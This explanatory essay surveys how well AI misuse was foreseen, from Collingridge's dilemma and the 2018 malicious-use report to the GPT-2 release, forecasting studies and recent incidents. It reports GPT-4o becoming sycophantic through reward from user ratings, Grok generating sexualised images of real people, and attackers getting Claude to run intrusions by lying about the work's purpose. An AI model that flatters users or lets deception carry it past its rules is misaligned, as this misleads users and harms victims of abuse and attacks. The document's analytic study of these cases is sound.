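The list gives developers good questions to ask themselves, but it is weak as a theory because almost any case fits it in hindsight, often under several headings. The mousepox experiment could fall under ignorance of the literature, error in reading it, or preoccupation with pest control, and nothing in the four histories shows which is correct.

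### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can yet tell what changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

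Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For an AI developer, this advice might favour keeping a model on its own servers over publishing the weights.

Fission fits the dilemma well. While the research was confined to a few laboratories, nobody knew which results mattered, and when the danger became clear in 1939, Szilard could not persuade even a small group of physicists to keep their results secret. Control over the mousepox result ended much more abruptly, at publication, because a team can withhold a paper but can't recall it once it is published. Urbina and colleagues similarly note that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

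Facebook's experience in Myanmar fits Collingridge's dilemma badly. The company had plenty of information while its audience there was still small, and hiring more Burmese speakers would have been cheap. Change still wasn't very difficult by 2018, when Facebook expanded its reviewing team and banned senior generals within months. For years, the company had both the knowledge and the power to act. A developer that invokes the dilemma should therefore have to show that the information was unavailable, not just that it failed to reach the people in charge.

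### Did nobody foresee it, or did nobody ask?

It is fair to say that nobody before 1933 foresaw fission, or at least the pathway to it. If Rutherford had asked every physicist in Europe how to release the atom's energy, none could have given him a workable answer.

The mousepox experimenters could probably have learned more by asking immunologists nearby, though the evidence for this dates from after the experiment. There is little doubt that the drug designers could have learned more by asking others, because a single question from outside was enough to alert them to the harmful use. That is encouraging, since inviting developers to a conference takes little effort. It is also worrying, because Urbina and colleagues point out that many hundreds of companies do similar work, and most of them will not have had such an invitation.

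The people who understood the danger travelled to Facebook's headquarters to explain it, so the company did not need to seek them out. Their knowledge was mostly about Myanmar, including its history of communal violence, what certain insults meant, and how rumours spread there. Testing in California would not have revealed this. In-house testing is likely to miss many misuses of AI models too, because developers know far more about their models than about the places where people use them.

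In perhaps three of the four cases, "nobody foresaw it" meant that the makers had not consulted, or had not listened to, people who could have told them. This does not show that developers can foresee most harms simply by asking around. A company that consults a thousand experts will hear about far more dangers than it can guard against, and it will struggle to tell in advance which experts are right. Facebook operated in more than 150 countries, so judging how badly it erred over Myanmar would require knowing in how many other countries activists gave it equally grave warnings, and how many of those warnings came true. Even so, Facebook had less excuse for missing the danger in Myanmar, because the Mandalay riots had already shown that it was real.

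### The warnings that nobody remembers

Four cases are too few to support any percentage, and they are a biased sample. People retell these stories, like those of fertiliser bombs and hijacked airliners, because they are surprising. Misuses that makers foresaw and prevented are missing from the sample, so foresight looks rarer than it is.

Most mistaken warnings are forgotten, which makes the correct ones look more impressive than they should. Specialists remember the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California because it was famous. Biologists met there to discuss new techniques for combining DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease. No such epidemic followed. The precautions they agreed on may have helped, or the danger may never have been great.

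Retellings of a correct warning tend to leave out the mistakes made along the way. Popular accounts usually include Szilard's sudden insight in London about the nuclear chain reaction, but omit his mistake about beryllium and the letter in which he gave up the patent. An Admiralty official who read that letter in December 1938 could reasonably have concluded that the chain reaction was a false alarm.

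## Early predictions of AI misuse and what happened

Researchers published lists of ways AI could be misused several years before ChatGPT appeared. The lists are dated, so anyone can compare them with later events without relying on memory. A prediction may be right about the category of harm but wrong about the pathway, timing or scale.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to attack others. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), giving developers a public warning about such misuse. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

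Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would lower the labour cost of attacks. A fraudster who researches one victim and writes a personal email is more likely to succeed than one who sends the same email to thousands of people, but the research takes time and skill. If software does the research and the writing, the fraudster can send thousands of personal emails, even in a language he doesn't speak. They applied the same reasoning to hacking, surveillance and propaganda. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice or flying a swarm of drones, and thought attacks would become harder to trace.

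Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their predictions extend to early 2023. Their scenarios vary greatly in detail. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. Another is little more than a prediction that hackers will use AI to choose better targets and avoid detection, which would be difficult to prove wrong. They did not present any of the scenarios as definitive forecasts, and they expected people to invent misuses that were not on the list.

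*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made good predictions about fake video. It covered the next five years and predicted realistic videos of national leaders saying things they had never said. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video circulated in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and fooled few people, but it appeared within the five years. The paper also suggested that a fraudster might eventually pose as someone else in a video call. In early 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a call with convincing fakes of colleagues.

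None of the report's scenarios involves sexual images, although deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI, got their name in late 2017 from a Reddit user who posted pornography with celebrities' faces. The report also covers only deliberate attacks. It describes unintended harms as important but outside its scope, which excludes cases such as a chatbot that harms a user by being too agreeable.

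### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not come

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists four ways to misuse it: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing emails. It also mentions other applications "we can't yet anticipate". Because it feared such misuse, OpenAI held back the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

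In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 and watching for misuse at each stage. It released the full model in November, with an account of what it had seen. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no evidence of anyone doing so. These people showed little technical understanding, and most lost interest by mid-May, once the news coverage had died down.

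The model was good enough for at least one of the predicted misuses. Researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked news stories written by the two largest versions, and readers rated the stories about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI had therefore judged the ability correctly but apparently overestimated how many people would soon use it for harm. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring was limited, because governments and other skilled groups are difficult to track. Nine months is also a short time, and for most of it the largest version was available only to OpenAI's partners and to anyone able to build a copy.

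In 2019, it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. Solaiman and colleagues' most accurate prediction was that someone would eventually offer the public an easy way to generate text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse language models, much as an app had let them make deepfakes. They called this "a substantial threat but hard to predict exactly when it might occur". Seven months later, OpenAI itself began offering access to a much stronger model, GPT-3. OpenAI largely controlled when this happened, and it started with a small group of users and reviewed what they planned to build.

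Staged release has limits as a method for discovering misuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that it may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access so that a wider range of uses is discovered. The method also depends on keeping the larger versions secret. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

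### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) concludes that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The company had focused on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Once outsiders had access to GPT-3, OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing it for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

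OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse since 2019. It admits that it expected some of these misuses but underestimated how common they would be, an error that doesn't show in a list without probabilities.

OpenAI correctly anticipated that people might use GPT-3 to spread misleading material, but it designed a safeguard for the wrong method. Earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. When it tested longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

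OpenAI published no figures for each type of misuse, so outsiders could not check its ranking. The ranking may also reflect who gets caught. Someone selling miracle cures through thousands of similar messages is easy to spot, while a government agency has the skill and the motive to look like an ordinary customer. Influence operations may therefore have been more common than OpenAI thought in 2022, although the company had looked harder for them than for any other misuse.

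### Predictable performance and unpredictable abilities

Developers also have to foresee what a model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all then at Anthropic, argued that a model's overall performance is easy to predict but its particular abilities and uses are not.

Overall performance here means the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the training data and the computation. If L is the loss and C the computation, the relation is roughly

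L = aC^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that developers can estimate from small models. Each tenfold increase in computation then cuts the loss by the same percentage. This makes it much safer to invest in a large model, because the developer can calculate beforehand roughly how good it will be on average.

A model's average performance across tasks is a poor guide to its performance on any one of them. Ganguli and colleagues point out that every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher model did little better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice exam, but a very large version scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the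 weather, since a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

If dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow, tests on a small model may give no warning about a larger one. That would undermine much of the reasoning behind the staged release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

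In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps are an artefact of how researchers mark the tests. If the answer to a sum has three digits, and the model has an independent probability p of getting each one right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. As p rises from 20 per cent to 43 and then 93 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.8 per cent to 8 and then 80. The values of p are invented, but the results closely match the jump in GPT-3's addition. A researcher who gave marks for each correct digit would have seen the model improving before the jump.

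The objection to this is that a partly correct answer is rarely useful. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so for practical purposes the ability does appear suddenly. Schaeffer and his colleagues' argument still matters to developers because, if it is right, they may be able to forecast a dangerous ability by measuring progress on its parts. But this helps only with dangers that somebody has already identified, since developers need to know which ability to measure.

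The dispute does not affect Ganguli and colleagues' other point, which is that users can ask a model for anything, so nobody may know that it can do something until someone asks. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them the use of the whole model. Better tests of arithmetic, or of anything else on a developer's list, would not have predicted what players would type.

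### Sexual images and Grok

By the end of 2025, making sexual images of real people without their consent was one of the best-known misuses of AI, and whole websites were devoted to it. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a feature for editing pictures on X, Musk's social network. SpaceDaily reported that users could alter photographs of real people with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes".

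The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that Grok did so over nine days. It also reports a higher estimate, of about 3 million sexualised images, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. With some help from AI, the organisation classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, or 65 per cent, and applied that rate to the about 4.6 million images Grok had made.

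Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This figure is less certain than the total because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Both figures may also include some images of imaginary or consenting people. Even so, The New York Times found that Grok had produced more sexualised deepfakes in a few days than other websites had in total.

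X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes a defence of Grok that says "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do "something unexpected". Users mostly seem to have asked in plain words for what they wanted, and changing photographs was what the feature was for, so hacking seems a poor excuse. Anyone who knew about deepfakes could have described this kind of misuse before launch.

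The scale was harder to predict, but there were clues. Older tools required people to find a specialised app or website, whereas Grok was built into a social network that already had the photographs and the audience. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that easy interfaces would let unskilled people misuse AI, and gave a deepfake app as an example.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is asking, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Foresight would not have been enough without effective safeguards. Taylor Wessing cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the morning after the restrictions, and IBTimes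 UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images remained on the platform.

### The chatbot that agreed too much

People have worried about emotional attachment to chatbots for half a century. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described his alarm at how readily people had confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot he had built a decade earlier. His warning was too general for a company in 2025 to use in deciding what to change.

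On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

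OpenAI's pre-release checks then failed in several ways. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as would be expected because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

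OpenAI had foreseen this kind of problem. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But none of this work was part of its pre-release checks. The tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whom Brundage and colleagues had worried about in 2018. In this case, OpenAI was trying to please its customers, who enjoyed it, and no attacker was involved.

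The company missed a change in how people used the product. It writes that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was "something we didn't see as much even a year ago" and had not been a primary focus. It could have learned of this before the update, without remarkable foresight, by studying its existing users. It deserves some credit for recognising the problem within two days and reversing the update in about another two. Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose mistakes show quickly and are easy to correct worked well here because the flattery was obvious, but it would work less well for a dependence that builds up over months.

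### AI-run cyber intrusions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to get into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without much human intervention.

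Brundage and colleagues had predicted this kind of misuse and, broadly, how it would happen. They wrote that attackers would use AI, alone or together with people, to automate more and more of their hacking. But they were considering what was plausible by early 2023, and the campaign came more than two and a half years later. Smaller or undetected attacks may have come earlier. Brundage and colleagues also mention a survey at a security conference in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

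In one scenario from the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", an AI system studies a victim to find her weakness and a freelancer then writes the malicious software. These roles were almost reversed in the campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, in which people chose the targets and the AI did most of the technical work. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that AI would make attacks harder to trace. Anthropic could investigate this campaign because the attackers were using a model on its own servers, although outsiders have to trust the company about who the attackers were.

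The attackers got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. The 2018 report discusses several weaknesses of AI systems, such as vulnerability to images designed to cause errors, but it does not discuss using conversation to get a model to break its rules. Models at the time could not handle language well enough for anyone to try this.

Anthropic's forecasts were much more recent, but it was still surprised. Its tests had shown Claude's hacking abilities doubling in six months, and it had already reported criminals using the model in attacks that people directed more closely. It had predicted that these abilities would keep growing, but it says that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale". Test scores can show that a model is becoming more useful to hackers, but they can't be used to tell when a capable group will build a system around it, and Anthropic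 learned that this had happened by monitoring its users.

### How the predictions compare

The table shows a rough grade for each prediction. "None" means the people who gave the warning took no definite position on that point.

| Warning | What happened | Category | Pathway | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos of leaders (2018) | Zelensky video, 2022 | Right | Right | Right | None |
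| AI-run hacking (2018) | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Right | Partly right | Too early | None |
| Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam with GPT-2 (2019) | Little visible misuse in nine months; spam later, with GPT-3 | Partly right | Right about easy access | Too early | Too high |
| Influence operations with GPT-3 (about 2020) | Many other misuses, including medical spam | Partly right | Wrong about long texts | None | Probably too high |
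| Sexual deepfakes (known since 2017) | Millions of Grok images, 2026 | Right | Right | None | None |
| Sycophancy (discussed at OpenAI before the update) | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Right | Missed | None | Too low |
| Growth in AI hacking (Anthropic, 2025) | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Right | Right | Too late | Too low |

The marks for category are high partly because category is the easiest thing to predict, and partly because of how the cases were chosen. Most cases are in the table because somebody warned about them, so harms that nobody predicted are missing. The table also leaves out warnings in the 2018 report that have yet to come true. It therefore cannot show what percentage of harms were predicted or what percentage of predictions came true. Some marks are also generous because whoever gave them already knew what had happened.

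Few of the early warnings included a date or an amount. Fake videos of leaders appeared within the predicted five years, but the other forecasts erred in both directions. Early forecasters expected skilled, malicious people to take up AI sooner than they visibly did. Later, developers underestimated how much their own customers would use it for ordinary purposes such as spam, cruelty and reassurance.

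It is reasonable to expect developers to know the main categories of misuse, most of which have been public for years. The table gives much less reason to expect them to know which will dominate, or when. But OpenAI hardly needed a forecast to catch sycophancy, nor did xAI to catch the Grok images, because both could have tested for these problems. OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy, and xAI could have tried the prompt "remove her clothes" before users did.

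## Surveys and experiments on how well people anticipate harm

Published warnings come from people who chose to write them, and few state a probability. Asking a whole group the same question in advance and recording every answer is a fairer test of foresight. Several research groups have done this for AI since 2022. Others have asked people to imagine harms without estimating their likelihood, and have built tools to help people think of more harms.

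### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what was then the largest study of expert opinion on whether language models could help people make biological weapons. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Over three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

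Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked how the risk would change in 13 scenarios where language models acquired various abilities. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5 per cent, five times as high. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

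Most participants did not expect a model to do this well until after 2030. In April 2025, only months after they answered, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. Models had probably also met the standard in another scenario, which involved long written answers about creating biological threats.

The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies kept the weights of their best models private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and if the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Developers control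 only some of the measures, because other firms sell the DNA.

Participants were wrong about the timing by five years or more, but it will be very hard to tell whether they were right about the risk. The chance of getting through 2028 without such an epidemic is 99.7 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent, and 98.5 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. A year without one would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.01.

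It is also unclear why the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. People told to imagine that a model matches the virologists by early 2026 may raise their estimates because of that ability itself, or because it implies that AI is advancing quickly in general. A developer deciding whether to restrict virology answers would want to know which reason explains the increase.

### Novices in the laboratory

Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but minimal instructions. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards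 removed.

Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with language models. The actual rates were 6.6 per cent (about five people) with the internet alone and 5.2 per cent (about four) with the models. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models.

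The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. There were only 17 virologists, so Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about who forecasts best. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

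Experts thus underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a test, and overestimated how much models would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Both errors matter to developers because a forecast of misuse has to cover both what the model knows and what a particular kind of person can do with it, and a high test score may be weak evidence of the latter. The trial does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, or what novices could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

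### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months instead would have done well.

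The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

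Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to regularly question AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Many of the experts must have expected this to happen much later than 2026.

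Some of the panel's other forecasts went out of date almost at once:

- In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so a little luck could have made a large difference.
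- In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while people were still filling in the survey.

An older study shows the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent. The participants also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than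 it turned out to be, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more of it, so their low forecasts for AI did not simply reflect pessimism about technology.

At least one bold forecast overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, AI 2027, which had predicted extremely fast progress. In early 2026 they estimated that actual progress on its numerical measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75 per cent. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he was one of the forecasters. But the institute reached a similar conclusion about its panel's short-term forecasts from its own records, so his choice of examples probably does not explain the result.

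### From wrong dates to wrong risks

These forecasts are mostly about what AI can do or how much money it makes, and misuse also depends on people. A mistake about abilities can still cause a large mistake about harm. Let C be the chance that AI acquires some dangerous ability by a given date. Then

risk = C × (risk with the ability) + (1 − C) × (risk without it)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent with the ability and 0.2 per cent without it, and gives the ability a 10 per cent chance of arriving in time. Her overall estimate is 0.33 per cent. If the ability has in fact arrived already, her estimate should be 1.5 per cent. She was wrong by a factor of more than four, although she made no mistake about terrorists or viruses. (The 0.2 and the 10 per cent are invented, but they give a total close to the experts' baseline.)

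Developers can reduce this problem by tying a precaution to an ability instead of a date, as companies' capability thresholds do. They then need to recognise the ability when it arrives, which is easier than predicting the date. Forecast dates still matter for precautions that take long to prepare. A law on DNA orders, for example, could take years to pass, and a legislature that believed the experts in early 2025 would have thought it had until 2030.

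Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people that included questions closer to misuse. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on difficult mathematics and machine-learning research problems, and somewhat too high on a test of fixing software. The largest error on any test was in cybersecurity, where forecasters expected a score of 62 per cent and the best model scored 82 per cent.

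The same people predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and a company may raise a rating as a precaution. Still, it is worrying that they did worst on cybersecurity and weapons, where a late warning would be most dangerous.

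Epoch AI suggests that many of the forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. They also doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. That doubt was wrong by OpenAI's standard, though the results from novices in Active Site's laboratory would give it some support.

A developer can't correct for all this by doubling every estimate of harm. That would have made the forecasts for the novices even worse, and OpenAI had already expected more misuse of GPT-2 than it found. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on national output or employment by now, but they underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Ordinary misuse such as spam probably grows with the number of users,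 so a developer that underestimates its sales is likely to underestimate this misuse too.

Choosing better forecasters is not an obvious solution. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on short-term questions had no consistent view of long-term risks, so their accuracy gave little guidance on whose fears to take seriously. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the formula. A developer could easily use both methods, at least for anything that already has a trend, which a new kind of misuse does not.

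### Experts who disagree about catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the next five years. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then change their answers. The worst level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

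The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. They also judged that developers of general-purpose models, along with governments and other regulators, were the most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable to them.

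The other study's probabilities are hard to reconcile with those of the institute's panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on that panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, the chance that it would be by 2031 was one in four. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031, for an event that could be 20,000 times less deadly than the other study's catastrophe.

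If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. The risks are not independent, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings. But even if they overlapped completely, the chance would be no lower than 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely risk.

Differences in wording explain some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues counted gradual harm and damage to things like privacy and democratic norms, while the panel considered a single event. Asking people to spread probability over five levels of severity may also lead them to put some on the worst level just because it is listed. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Their ranking of the risks is probably more useful to a developer than the percentages.

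The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents forecasts from four leading language models, after one model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard forecasting test in July. The models' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6 per cent, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the expert panel. Models can answer many more such questions than people can and update their answers daily, but a good record on past events is only weak evidence that they can forecast unprecedented disasters.

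Some of the panel's predictions will be much easier to check. Its members thought a major harm was most likely to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less likely to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. They also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's total will show which figure was closer, but not how much of the crime involved AI.

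### Asking researchers to imagine harms

People can only estimate the probability of a harm that somebody has thought of. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required researchers to include a statement in their papers on the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. This was an unusually large exercise in foresight by people who build AI.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of these statements in 2021. They sorted the statements by subject, such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and looked at how specific and how certain they were. The study shows what researchers write about the effects of their work when a conference requires it. It had no comparison group of researchers who wrote without the requirement, and it did not track how people later used the research. The researchers who wrote the statements also wanted their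 papers accepted, which gave them a reason to mention only one or two uncontroversial harms. That year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed possible negative effects.

In a study published in 2023, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists. Most considered it important to think about unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no established procedure for it and were under pressure to publish quickly. Similarly, the drug designers had never considered misuse until a conference invited them to. This suggests that some harms go unforeseen because nobody has taken the time to consider them.

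### Tools that list harms

In 2023 Buçinca and colleagues tried to make the search for harms more systematic with a tool called AHA! ("anticipating harms of AI"). It takes a planned use of AI and produces short stories, each combining a way the system might go wrong with a person it might affect, but leaves the harm blank. Paid online workers and a language model then fill in the blanks.

Together, the workers and the model produced 4,113 harms for five planned uses, a more varied set than either came up with alone. Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people who work on responsible AI, who said the tool had turned up affected groups and harms they would not have thought of. Some worried that reading through harms would replace thinking them up. That worry is reasonable, because there were over 800 harms for each use, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each harm would need more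 than 27 hours per use.

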